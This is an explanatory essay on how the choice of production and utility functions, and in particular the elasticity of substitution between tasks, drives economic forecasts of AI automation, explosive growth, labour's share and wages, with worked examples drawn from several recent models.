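# How the choice of equations shapes conclusions about AI takeoff, automation and welfare

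## What a functional form is, and why it matters most far from the data

An economic model is a set of equations relating quantities such as the machines, workers and research effort that go into an economy and the output, wages and profits that come out of it. Economists and forecasters use such models to work out what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do to growth, pay and human welfare. Nobody has observed an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, so forecasters have to extend past relationships to conditions far outside past experience. Their conclusions depend heavily on functional form, meaning the shape of an equation as distinct from its numbers.

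A modeller makes three separate choices. The first is which quantities to include. An equation whose only inputs are machines and workers cannot represent a shortage of land or energy. The second is the functional form, which is the shape of the equation that joins those quantities. It determines whether machines add to what workers produce, multiply it, or run into a limit set by the supply of workers. The third is the parameters, the numbers that fit the equation to a particular economy.

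All three are easy to see in the model that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built for the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, described in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Its quantities include labour, capital and a great many tasks, but not land as a separate quantity. Its formula combines the tasks so that each partly limits the others, and the parameter that controls how much is set at 0.5. In the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, US output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent above its path without AI. The scenarios use the same equations and differ only in parameters, such as the share of tasks that AI affects. The spread from 1.6 to 32 percent therefore reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in an equation. It does not include structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equation itself.

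### Production functions

A production function gives the output that comes from a set of inputs. Here, Y is output, X is the input of interest (such as machines) and Z is everything else. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output. They also assume that competition between firms pushes the pay of each input to its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Under constant returns, these payments add up exactly to total output, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. Each input's pay can therefore be expressed as a share of income.

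The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ percent. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-checkout machines and cashiers. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, such as autopilots and pilots. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes more plentiful earns a smaller share of income, because its relative price falls by more than its relative quantity rises.

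Papers in this literature mostly use four functional forms. The inputs X and Z are measured in units that make each equal to 1 today, and a is the share of income that X earns today.

- Linear, or perfect substitutes (σ infinite): Y = aX + (1 − a)Z.
- Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1): Y = X^a · Z^(1−a). The income shares stay at a and 1 − a whatever happens to the inputs.
- CES, short for constant elasticity of substitution: Y = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.
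- Fixed proportions (σ = 0): Y = min(X, Z). Extra bicycle wheels are useless without extra frames.

The CES formula includes the other three forms. It is linear at ρ = 1, approaches Cobb-Douglas as ρ goes to 0, and approaches fixed proportions as ρ goes to −∞. So the distinction between form and parameter is a little blurred here, since changing ρ turns one named form into another. But the assumption that σ is the same at every mix of inputs is part of the form, because no value of σ removes it.

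### A tenth more of an input, and a thousand times more

Suppose X earns one third of income, so a = 1/3, and hold Z at 1. Now raise X by 10%, to 1.1.

With perfect substitutes, output is 1.1/3 + 2/3 = 1.033, a rise of 3.3%. Under Cobb-Douglas, it is 1.1^(1/3) = 1.032, a rise of 3.2%. Under CES with σ = 0.3, ρ is (0.3 − 1)/0.3 = −2.333, so output is (1.1^(−2.333)/3 + 2/3)^(1/ρ) = 0.9335^(−0.4286) = 1.030, a rise of 3.0%.

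When X rises to 1,000, perfect substitutes give 1,000/3 + 2/3 = 334, and Cobb-Douglas gives the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. Under CES, 1,000^(−2.333) is one ten-millionth, so the X term adds almost nothing to the bracket, and the result is (2/3)^(−0.4286) = 1.19.

| X multiplied by | Perfect substitutes | Cobb-Douglas | CES, σ = 0.3 | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 1.030 | 1 |
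| 2 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.15 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 10 | 1.19 | 1 |

The fixed-proportions form differs from the others even after a small change. The other three forms give answers within a third of a percentage point of one another after a 10% change. That gap would be hard to detect in real output figures, because technology, hours and the business cycle all change at the same time. After a thousandfold change, the largest of the three answers is about 280 times the smallest. Models of AI involve changes on this larger scale, because computing power and copies of software can multiply in a way that workers and buildings cannot.

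A short expansion shows why the forms agree nearby. Write x for the natural logarithm of X. For small changes,

ln Y ≈ a·x + ½·a(1 − a)·ρ·x².

The leading term contains only the income share. The elasticity enters through ρ, which multiplies x², the square of the log change. For a 10% rise, x² is about 0.009. For a thousandfold rise it is about 48, and the approximation no longer holds. Korinek and colleagues rely on the same property for their rough calculations, which hold to first order for any constant-returns technology in an efficient economy. In their substantial scenario, AI performs 12% of all task instances and lowers the log cost of each by 0.45. The rough formula gives a productivity gain of 3.2%, compared with 2.9% in the exact solution of their CES model. They warn that the approximation may fail when the gains are large, so their simulations use exact solutions, which depend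 on the functional form.

Income shares are more informative than output. After the 10% rise, X earns 35.5% of income with perfect substitutes, 33.3% under Cobb-Douglas and 28.6% under CES with σ = 0.3. Economists can therefore estimate σ from shares and prices, though they disagree considerably about its value. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to today's mix of inputs. Trammell and Korinek note that σ may change with the ratio of labour to capital, or over time. Two production functions can match on output, shares and σ today and still diverge when X increases a thousandfold.

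### Utility functions

A utility function does for wellbeing what a production function does for output: it turns consumption into a measure of how well off someone is. Its curvature describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. The standard choice is CRRA utility (the letters stand for constant relative risk aversion):

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ln c when γ = 1.

Under this formula, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ). A person whose consumption doubles values the next dollar half as much as before if γ = 1, and a quarter as much if γ = 2. Far from today's consumption level, the results for different values of γ diverge, just as the production functions do. A thousandfold rise in consumption is worth about 74 times as much as a doubling if γ = 0.5, ten times as much if γ = 1, and only twice as much if γ = 2, because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1.

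A constant γ is also an assumption about shape, and it can determine a conclusion about growth. Suppose machines build machines and keep getting better at it. People might save less as they grow richer, which would stop growth from accelerating. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (a shorter and more technical version of their review), show that this cannot happen if curvature is constant or bounded. Saving would fall fast enough only if curvature rose quickly and without limit as consumption grew.

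When there are several goods, economists reuse the production formulas, with goods in place of inputs and utility in place of output. The usual versions build in homothetic preferences, meaning the share of spending on each good does not change as people get richer.

### Why modellers choose convenient forms

Economists use these forms partly because the equations can be solved. Taking logarithms turns Cobb-Douglas into a straight line, and a two-input CES function needs just an income share and one elasticity. The forms can also produce stable long-run growth. Since roughly the Industrial Revolution, output per person in rich countries has grown at a fairly constant rate and labour has taken a fairly constant share of income. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor facts, and a model that reproduces them looks sensible. Korinek and colleagues, for example, let new ideas raise the productivity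 of labour alone because this gives steady growth without AI. They report that letting ideas raise capital's productivity too would change little by 2030, but more over longer horizons.

Trammell and Korinek blame the scarcity of research on explosive growth on a norm of studying only cases in which long-run growth is constant, and point out that growth has sped up over many centuries. A Cobb-Douglas model of capital and labour also assumes a constant. It fixes labour's share of income, so it rules out in advance that better technology could lower that share, and it could not account for the share's fall across advanced economies since the 1980s. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the move to CES as the remedy.

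Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) offered a test for such simplifications. All theory rests on assumptions that are not quite true, he wrote, but an assumption is "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and crucial assumptions need to be reasonably realistic. He was criticising the growth model of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. In that model, as Solow (1994) explained, growth has to equal both the combined growth of the labour force and its productivity, and the saving rate times output per unit of capital, but nothing makes these two quantities equal. If people save a fifth of income and a unit of capital yields 0.25 units of output a year, output grows by 5%. If the labour force and its productivity together grow by only 3%, the economy runs out of labour. If they grow by 7%, unemployment keeps rising. Solow traced this knife-edge to the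 assumption that production uses capital and labour in fixed proportions. If firms can use more capital per worker, then in the 3% case output per unit of capital gradually falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and growth settles at 3%.

A convenient form is harmless when the question concerns small changes, or when the result holds for a whole family of forms. Trammell and Korinek give an example of the second case, using constant-returns functions of capital and labour in which extra capital has diminishing returns. When each input is paid its marginal product, the payments add up to total output, and differentiating that identity shows that more capital can never lower the marginal product of labour. Within this family, more machines therefore cannot reduce the average wage, whatever the value of σ.

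### How wide a range standard models allow

That guarantee no longer holds when the modeller changes which quantities the model includes. The same review (Trammell and Korinek, revised in September 2025 and published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026) puts the main models of full automation into common notation. The table gives the models' long-run results for automated production, assuming that technical progress comes to favour capital.

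| Assumption about production | Growth | Labour's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are good but imperfect substitutes for labour | The growth rate itself grows exponentially | Falls to zero | Accelerate like output |
| Machines are perfect substitutes | The same | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Machines replace labour in making machines; consumer goods are Cobb-Douglas | The same | Stays positive | Accelerate like output |
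| Imperfect substitutes, with land as a Cobb-Douglas input | A higher steady rate | Falls to zero | May rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, with land as a Cobb-Douglas input | A higher steady rate | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

Automating only research gives an even wider range of outcomes for growth, from no clear change to a finite-time singularity, where the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. Literal infinity is physically impossible, so such a path can only describe the economy until it reaches some limit.

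The differences in the wage column are less abrupt than they look. With labour and its productivity held constant, the wage in the CES case rises with output to the power 1/σ. If output grows a thousandfold, the wage rises about 32-fold if σ = 2, fourfold if σ = 5 and by 15% if σ = 50. A very high σ and an infinite one therefore imply similar wages for a long time, although as output grows without limit, the wage also does so in the first case but stays constant in the second.

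Land shows clearly how functional form affects long-run growth. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5%. Land eventually halts growth if it is a complement to everything else, but imposes no lasting drag if it is a substitute. They use the intermediate Cobb-Douglas case, in which long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by one minus capital's share. Full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, so 1% annual growth in technology supports 20% annual economic growth instead of 1.5%.

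The authors attach no probabilities to these cases, but they regard faster growth and a collapsing labour share as robust results of fully automated production, with the Cobb-Douglas consumer sector as a rare exception. They treat wages as open, and one of their examples shows how little past data can tell us about them. Korinek and Donghyun Suh fitted a CES model to macroeconomic data and found that wages rise during automation, then fall and stagnate at a low level. But the data determine only a combination of labour's weight in the formula and each worker's productivity. At σ = 0.5, doubling or halving both leaves every past figure unchanged. Once machines substitute perfectly for people, the doubled version gives a wage four times the original estimate and the halved version a quarter of it.

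## How substitution between tasks sets the gains from automation

Machines usually take over work piece by piece. An insurer's software may check the figures on a claim years before it can telephone the claimant. Economists who study automation therefore divide production into many tasks and use the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, to measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

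Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, write output as

Y = Z · [∫ α_i · Y_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

This is the CES function again, with a whole range of tasks in place of two inputs. Y_i is the amount of task i, α_i is its weight, and Z is productivity that benefits every task equally. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task:

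Y_i = ψ_Ki · K_i + ψ_Li · L_i.

Here ψ_Ki is the amount of task i that one machine completes, and ψ_Li is the amount that one worker completes. Firms use machines or workers, whichever cost less per unit of the task. Automation means that firms switch a task from workers to machines because machines have become cheaper.

Substitution is perfect inside each task and limited between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes every task essential. Some tasks, which they call weak links, cap total output no matter how much the economy produces of the others.

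Jones and Tonetti also hold the list of tasks fixed because of their choice of σ. When tasks are complements, adding a new one can reduce output, because it is one more thing that has to get done. They therefore treat innovation as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

If costs change smoothly, a firm gains nothing at the moment it switches a task from people to machines. Suppose a clerk processes a batch of forms for $20, and the cost of doing it with software has just fallen to $20. The firm saves nothing by switching today. It gains later, as the software keeps getting cheaper while the clerk still costs $20. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They calculate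 that if US firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

The 87% figure depends on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. It also depends on an unusual measurement, for which Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool go through lists of tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half what the tool estimated, their lower bound on the machines' lead in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

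### Infinite productivity in a third of the economy

An extreme case shows how much σ matters. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of today's costs, while nothing happens to the rest. Call the two groups A and B, and measure both in units that make them equal to 1 today. Then

Y^ρ = s · A^ρ + (1 − s) · B^ρ.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As A goes to infinity, A^ρ therefore goes to zero and the first term vanishes. B is still 1, so Y^ρ = 1 − s. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the gain in output:

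Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which they put at about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so infinitely productive software raises output by about 2%. At σ = 0.3, the gain is 0.9%. They also apply it to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour earns around two-thirds of GDP and they assign half of that to cognitive tasks, so s = 1/3. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in these tasks multiplies output by 1.19 (the draft prints 1.18).

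### What the freed workers do next

That calculation is made "assuming no other changes", which is a strong assumption. If machines do all the cognitive work at no cost, the people who used to do it can do something else. The formula keeps B at its old level, so it leaves out anything they might contribute to B.

Suppose instead that everything employed in group A moves to group B and is equally productive there. Group A used a share s of all inputs, so the inputs in group B grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and B grows with them. Multiplying the earlier gain by this factor adds 1 to the exponent:

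Y = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)).

The table gives the factor by which output rises when s = 1/3. At σ = 0.3, this factor is now 1.78 instead of 1.19.

| σ | Other tasks unchanged | Freed inputs move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.38 | 5.06 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 58 |
| approaching 1 | no limit | no limit |

At low values of σ, whether freed workers move to other tasks matters more than σ itself. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 adds about 0.36 to the gain if other tasks stay as they were (first column), while letting the freed workers move (second column) adds at least 0.57. The gap between the columns also widens as s, the share of the economy that machines take over, rises. If s is 95% and σ is 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold when other tasks stay as they were and 72-fold when the freed workers move.

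The second column overstates the gain in the cognitive example, though. The rest of the economy there is half other labour and half capital, and an accountant can retrain as an electrician but cannot replace capital. If the freed workers double the workforce in the remaining labour tasks and capital stays fixed, output rises by a factor of about 1.48. Even this assumes that they do the new work as well as the people already doing it. The 1.19 figure seems reasonable for the first year or two after a sudden change, but too low for a change that takes a generation. Elsewhere in the paper, Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting does let workers move to the tasks that machines have not taken, and the exponent there is 1/(1 − σ).

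The largest numbers in the table need a different caution because they assume that machines become infinitely productive. With σ at 0.3, a tenfold rise in productivity gives nearly all of the 1.19. With σ at 0.75, a thousandfold rise gives a factor of 2.9, against a limit of 3.38. At 0.9, it gives only 5.9, against a limit of 38. When σ is close to 1, the gain therefore depends heavily on how productive the machines become.

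### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Many estimates of AI's effect avoid σ by relying on a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, if one producer becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by 1% times that producer's sales as a share of GDP. For a group of tasks, the gain therefore equals their share of costs multiplied by the average saving.

The theorem holds because an efficient economy already uses each input where it is worth most. After a small improvement, moving workers and machines around brings almost no further benefit, so the gain doesn't depend on σ or the network of suppliers.

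In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Acemoglu applied a version of the theorem to existing estimates of how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each. He calculated a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. AI would produce that gain, for example, by cutting costs by 14% on tasks worth 5% of GDP, since 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.007.

This number would be small under other equations too. With the same 14% and 5%, a CES function with σ = 0.3 gives about 0.6%, and perfect substitution between tasks gives about 0.8%, if no inputs move between tasks. The values put into the formula matter far more. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth every year, roughly ten times as much.

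A second criticism is that the calculation leaves out AI's most important effects, above all faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* accuses Acemoglu of excluding these while claiming to cover all of AI's effects on the economy. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields came to rely on computing in their research. Refining the cost-saving formula would not capture this, because an equation for the production of goods does not include the discovery of new technology.

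### How the approximation fails

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. As a sector becomes more productive its share of GDP changes, and the theorem uses the old share throughout. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended it to the second order. Write λ for the sector's share of sales in GDP and a for the change in the logarithm of its productivity. Then

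change in ln Y ≈ λ · a + ½ · (dλ/da) · a².

The first term is Hulten's. The second depends on how the share responds to productivity. In a simple economy with no intermediate goods, Baqaee and Farhi derive this response for two extreme cases:

- If labour cannot move between sectors, dλ/da = λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/σ).
- If labour moves freely, dλ/da = λ(1 − λ)(σ − 1).

Both corrections are zero in a Cobb-Douglas economy (σ = 1), so Hulten's theorem holds there for changes of any size. Both are negative when σ is below 1, so the theorem overstates the gains from progress and understates the damage from setbacks. With σ = 0.3, the correction is more than three times as large when labour cannot move as when it can.

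The table shows the factor by which total output rises when this is applied to a sector that makes up a third of the economy, with σ = 0.3.

| Sector's productivity multiplied by | Hulten's theorem | With second-order correction, labour fixed | Exact CES, labour fixed | Exact CES, labour mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.032 | 1.030 | 1.030 | 1.032 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 0.54 | 1.19 | 1.56 |

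For a tenfold improvement, the correction makes the estimate less accurate. It implies that output falls by nearly half, because the squared term grows without limit. The correction shows when Hulten's theorem starts to go wrong, but it cannot replace the full equation.

Corrections of this kind matter for events that economists have observed. Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, so they have the same importance under Hulten's theorem, although losing a large part of the electricity supply would plainly do more harm. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi estimated the second-order term directly from the observed change in oil's share, which raised the estimated loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. They also calculated that the rising share of slow-growing bottleneck sectors in the US economy reduced total productivity growth between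 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

### How partial automation could still produce very fast growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach much larger gains than Jones and Tonetti's static example. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. They argue that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can effectively replace people in most or all tasks. They also argue that a burst of automation could raise output enough to meet the definition, even if the surge was temporary.

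Such a burst, with growth of 30% a year for ten years, multiplies output by 13.8. The task formula gives the share of the economy that machines must take over to produce that much growth. If σ = 0.3 and machines become infinitely productive at their tasks over the decade, that share is about 84% when freed inputs move to the remaining tasks and about 99.8% when the rest of the economy stays unchanged. So the same CES function with the same σ allows both a 19% gain and explosive growth. The two results differ in how much of the economy machines take over, how quickly they do it, and what happens to the people they replace.

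Erdil and Besiroglu's other arguments add reinvestment, which a static formula leaves out. An economy can build AI workers out of its own output, and those workers then produce the means to build more. In one of their models, output is a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and capital, technology stands still, and AI systems count as labour. Growth in this model exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000.

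The estimated cost is about $15,000 per worker. This comes from dividing the human brain's computation, taken to be 10^15 operations per second, by the computation that a dollar buys. At that price, a saving rate of 20% is enough, and rich countries have often saved that much. The calculation assumes that software can match the brain's efficiency and that AI systems can do everything a worker does.

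That last assumption accounts for most of the disagreement. With only one kind of labour in the equation, AI either replaces workers completely or does not count as labour at all, so no human task can remain as a weak link. When Jones and Tonetti let machines take over every task, growth explodes in their model too, even with σ at 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They advise against confidence in that figure, partly because it applies economic models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

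### Evidence that σ is below 1

Jones and Tonetti support their choice of 0.3 with estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Gechert and colleagues (2022) argue for an average of 0.3, based on a meta-analysis of many earlier studies. Oberfield and Raval (2021) found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti argue that these studies give an upper limit for substitution between tasks, which none of them measured. When machines become cheaper, firms do more of the tasks that already use machines and also switch other tasks to machines. The elasticity between tasks governs only the first response. Estimates based on capital and labour reflect both, so they should be higher.

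This reasoning seems sound if the task model is roughly right, but it leaves a wide range of possible gains. In the example where a third of the economy is automated, σ = 0.3 gives a gain of 1.19 and σ = 0.7 gives 2.58. If the freed inputs move to other tasks, the gains are 1.78 and 3.86. All of these are finite, so the evidence counts against the unlimited gains that appear when σ reaches 1, but it does not settle whether the gain is modest or large.

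Jones and Tonetti's other evidence comes from computers. The share of US business income that goes to computers and related technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power became far more plentiful over the same decades, so the falling share suggests an elasticity below 1.

The direction of the change in computers' share of income is informative, but its size is harder to interpret. Suppose that computing power relative to output has grown a thousandfold since 2000. In a CES function with a fixed set of uses for computers, σ = 0.3 would have cut their share by a factor of ten million. A fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would require σ of about 0.95, at which the gains from automation could be very large. Jones and Tonetti's model can account for the slow decline with a much lower σ, because in it firms keep finding new tasks for computers, and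 each new task pushes the share back up. This explanation is plausible and fits the share's rise in the late 1990s. But the share alone cannot show whether σ is low and computers gained many new uses, or σ is close to 1 and they gained few.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, also depends on how finely the economy is divided. Baqaee and Farhi note that whole sectors tend to be complements, while firms within a sector tend to be substitutes. Shoppers can easily switch bakeries, but they can't replace electricity with bread. Baqaee and Farhi also cite studies that put elasticities between intermediate inputs close to zero over the few years of a business cycle, when firms have little time to redesign what they do. A forecaster who takes σ from short-run data on broad sectors will predict small gains, and one who takes it from long-run data on similar firms will predict large ones. It is not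 obvious which grouping matches the division between tasks AI can do and tasks it cannot.

### What if σ changes along the way?

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried in 2025 to measure substitution along a division closer to that line. He divided work into tasks that people can do remotely, about 34% of the total according to an AI model's classification, and tasks that require someone to be present. He then fitted a CES function to US data from 2008 onwards, which include the mass shift to home working during the COVID-19 pandemic. The best fit put σ at about 12.

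Barnett's optimistic value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks was 10. At that value, output would rise about 300-fold if AI multiplied the remote workforce by 1,000. At his pessimistic value of 0.5, the same expansion would raise output by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on how much labour moved to the other tasks.

A published comment on the estimate raised two problems with the data, both of which push the estimate of σ upwards. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to do from home, so the shift provides little evidence about the tasks that didn't move. Government stimulus also supported output while offices stood empty, which made remote work look like a better replacement than it was. The comment also described the lower value as weak because it came from a rough guess about how consumers trade off food against other goods.

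Its other objection would apply even to perfect data. A single σ for the whole economy is a weighted average of many narrower elasticities, and the weights change as the economy changes. In a hypothetical example, accounting and bricklaying both need some remote work and some on-site work, in nearly fixed proportions, but accounting needs relatively more remote work. Customers switch readily between the two products, so when remote work becomes a little cheaper, they buy more accounting and less bricklaying. Across the whole economy, remote work then appears to substitute easily for on-site work. Once most of the on-site workers have moved into accounting, this kind of substitution is no longer possible. Each further unit of output still needs someone on site, and the economy-wide elasticity falls below 1.

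In one version of this model, σ starts slightly above 10 and output stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level, however much remote work AI supplies. In Barnett's economy, σ stays at 10 and output rises 300-fold. Aggregate data from before the change could hardly distinguish the two economies, but data on how each industry combines its own inputs might.

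## How the hardest tasks decide long-run growth and wages

Estimates like Barnett's start from a given amount of automation and work out how much output rises. A forecast that runs for decades also needs a rule for which tasks machines take over next, and when. Growth models supply this rule by ordering every task in the economy from the easiest for machines to the hardest, with a curve that gives the productivity of machines relative to people at each one. Past automation provides evidence about the easy end of the curve. People still do the hardest tasks, so nobody has observed how machines will perform them, and the modeller has to choose the curve's shape there.

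### A curve fitted to four-fifths of the tasks

Jones and Tonetti turn their task model into a forecasting model by adding such a curve. They number the tasks from 0 to 1 and write the productivity of machines and people at task i as

ψ_Ki = Q^(θ_K) · f(i) and ψ_Li = Q^(θ_L).

Q is the economy's stock of ideas, and the exponents θ_K and θ_L determine how much a larger stock improves machines and people. The curve itself is

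f(i) = (1 − i)^μ / [1 + μ0 · (1 − i)^μ] + f̄.

It falls from the easy tasks near 0 to the hard ones near 1. A larger μ makes it fall faster at the hard end, and f̄ shifts the whole curve up or down.

When the model follows the history of US private business, new ideas improve machines (θ_K = 4.13) much faster than people (θ_L = 0.5). As ideas accumulate, machines become cheaper than workers at one task after another. This raises output, which also raises research spending because research receives a fixed share of output. But ideas also get harder to find. If the stock of ideas doubles, the same research spending produces only a quarter as many new ones.

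Jones and Tonetti fit μ and μ0 to capital's share of income and to the share of tasks that machines perform, in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. According to the AI tool that also supplied the data for their growth accounting, machines performed 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The fit doesn't use the hardest 19% of tasks, so the curve there is an extrapolation.

We can learn little about those tasks from past automation. For machines to be useless at the last 3% of tasks, the curve must reach zero at task 0.97. With μ = 3.93 and μ0 = 3.46 (the draft swaps these values, but only this order reproduces its results), that requires a shift, f̄, of about minus one millionth. At task 0.81, the frontier in 2023, the curve's height is about 0.0015. The shift that decides whether people always have essential work to do is therefore less than a tenth of 1% of the curve's height at the frontier, and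 no record of past automation is accurate enough to detect it.

### Three endings for the same past

Jones and Tonetti simulate three values of f̄. If it is negative, people must do 3% of tasks forever. If it is zero, machines approach the last task but never reach it. If it is positive, machines have some ability at every task, and rising wages eventually make them cheaper than people at all of them.

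Each case has two versions, which differ in how fast machines improve. In the private-business calibration, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. People improve by 0.5% a year in both.

| Hardest tasks | Private-business calibration | Computer-sector calibration |
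|---|---|---|
| 3% never automated | Growth rises for decades, then falls towards about 0.5%; capital's share of income falls to zero | Income stays finite |
| Last task approached but never reached | Growth keeps rising; capital's share stays near 36% | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |
| All tasks automated in finite time | Growth explodes; capital's share rises to 100% | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |

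The three paths end differently, but in the private-business calibration their growth rates are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth.

Because tasks are complements, nearly all income in the first ending eventually goes to the people doing the remaining 3%.

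Growth is much faster in the computer-sector calibration, passing 6% by 2030 and approaching 10% by 2040. But it starts at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the rate in the private-business version, so the break with history would already have begun by then. Jones and Tonetti regard the two calibrations as extremes and expect the outcome to be a mixture of the two.

### When the feedback exceeds one

In the middle ending, one number decides whether growth settles down or explodes. Jones and Tonetti define it as

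Φ = λ/(1 − φ) · [θ_L + θ_K · s/(1 − s)],

where s is capital's long-run share of income. The parameters λ = 1 and φ = −2 describe how research spending and existing ideas affect the discovery of new ones.

Φ measures the strength of the loop from output to ideas and back. Suppose output per person grows at rate g and the population at rate n, so total output grows at g + n. Research spending grows equally fast and produces new ideas, which raise output per person by Φ · (g + n). On a balanced path this must equal g, which gives

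g = Φn/(1 − Φ).

Jones and Tonetti set population growth at 1% a year.

| Φ | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% a year |
| 0.90 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 99% |
| 1 or more | No balanced path; growth accelerates without limit |

The private-business calibration gives Φ = 0.95, and the computer-sector calibration gives 2.06. The formula also makes long-run growth proportional to population growth, so if Φ is below 1 and the population stops growing, income will eventually stop growing too.

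The value of 0.95 for Φ is sensitive to capital's long-run share of income, which in this model is 1/[μ(1 − σ)], or 36% with μ at 3.93. If μ were 3.46 and nothing else changed, the share would be 41% and Φ would be 1.13, so growth would explode. The threshold for explosive growth is a capital share of just under 38%, and the share was 42% in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula that links Φ to quantities that economists can measure:

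Φ ≈ [improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / growth of output.

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With the paper's figures, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1, but other values change it considerably. With σ at 0.5, Φ is 1.3. With σ at 0.1, Φ is 0.8 and long-run growth is about 4%. If the AI tool overestimated the pace of automation twofold, Φ is 0.57 and long-run growth is 1.3%.

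Whether Φ is slightly below or slightly above 1 matters less over the next few decades than one might expect. In a simplified, single-equation version of the model, income becomes infinite after 1/[(Φ − 1) · g] years, where g is the initial growth rate. This gives 23 years for the computer-sector calibration (the full simulation takes about 40, because weak links slow growth) and about 370 years with Φ at 1.13 and initial growth of 2%. Unless machines improve as fast as computers have, their rate of improvement determines what happens this century, and the far end of the curve determines only what happens later.

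### Could the hardest tasks become easier?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objected that nothing in the model is specific to AI. One of the essay's suggestions is to add digital workers as a separate input, D, so that

Y_i = ψ_Ki · K_i + ψ_Li · L_i + ψ_Di · D_i.

Firms could build up D by investing in AI, which would ease the shortage of human labour.

Adding digital workers to the model would change less than it appears to, because firms can already accumulate machines that replace people perfectly within a task. A second input of this kind makes a difference only if it is good at tasks where ordinary machines are bad. In that case, the hard end of the curve f(i) is higher than Jones and Tonetti assumed, and if digital workers have some ability at every task, the economy reaches full automation. The suggestion is therefore best read as a claim about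 the shape of f(i), and the evidence for it would have to come from what AI systems can do at tasks that have not yet been automated.

Coey's more fundamental point concerns joint production, in which people and machines work on the same task. Many people use AI this way, but the model rules it out. Suppose people must always take part in the last 3% of tasks, but machines also contribute to them through a Cobb-Douglas function in which the machines' share is one-third. If machines improve by 4% a year and people by 0.5%, long-run growth is then 2.5% a year instead of 0.5%. Growth stays finite, but it is no longer limited to the rate at which people in the weak-link tasks improve.

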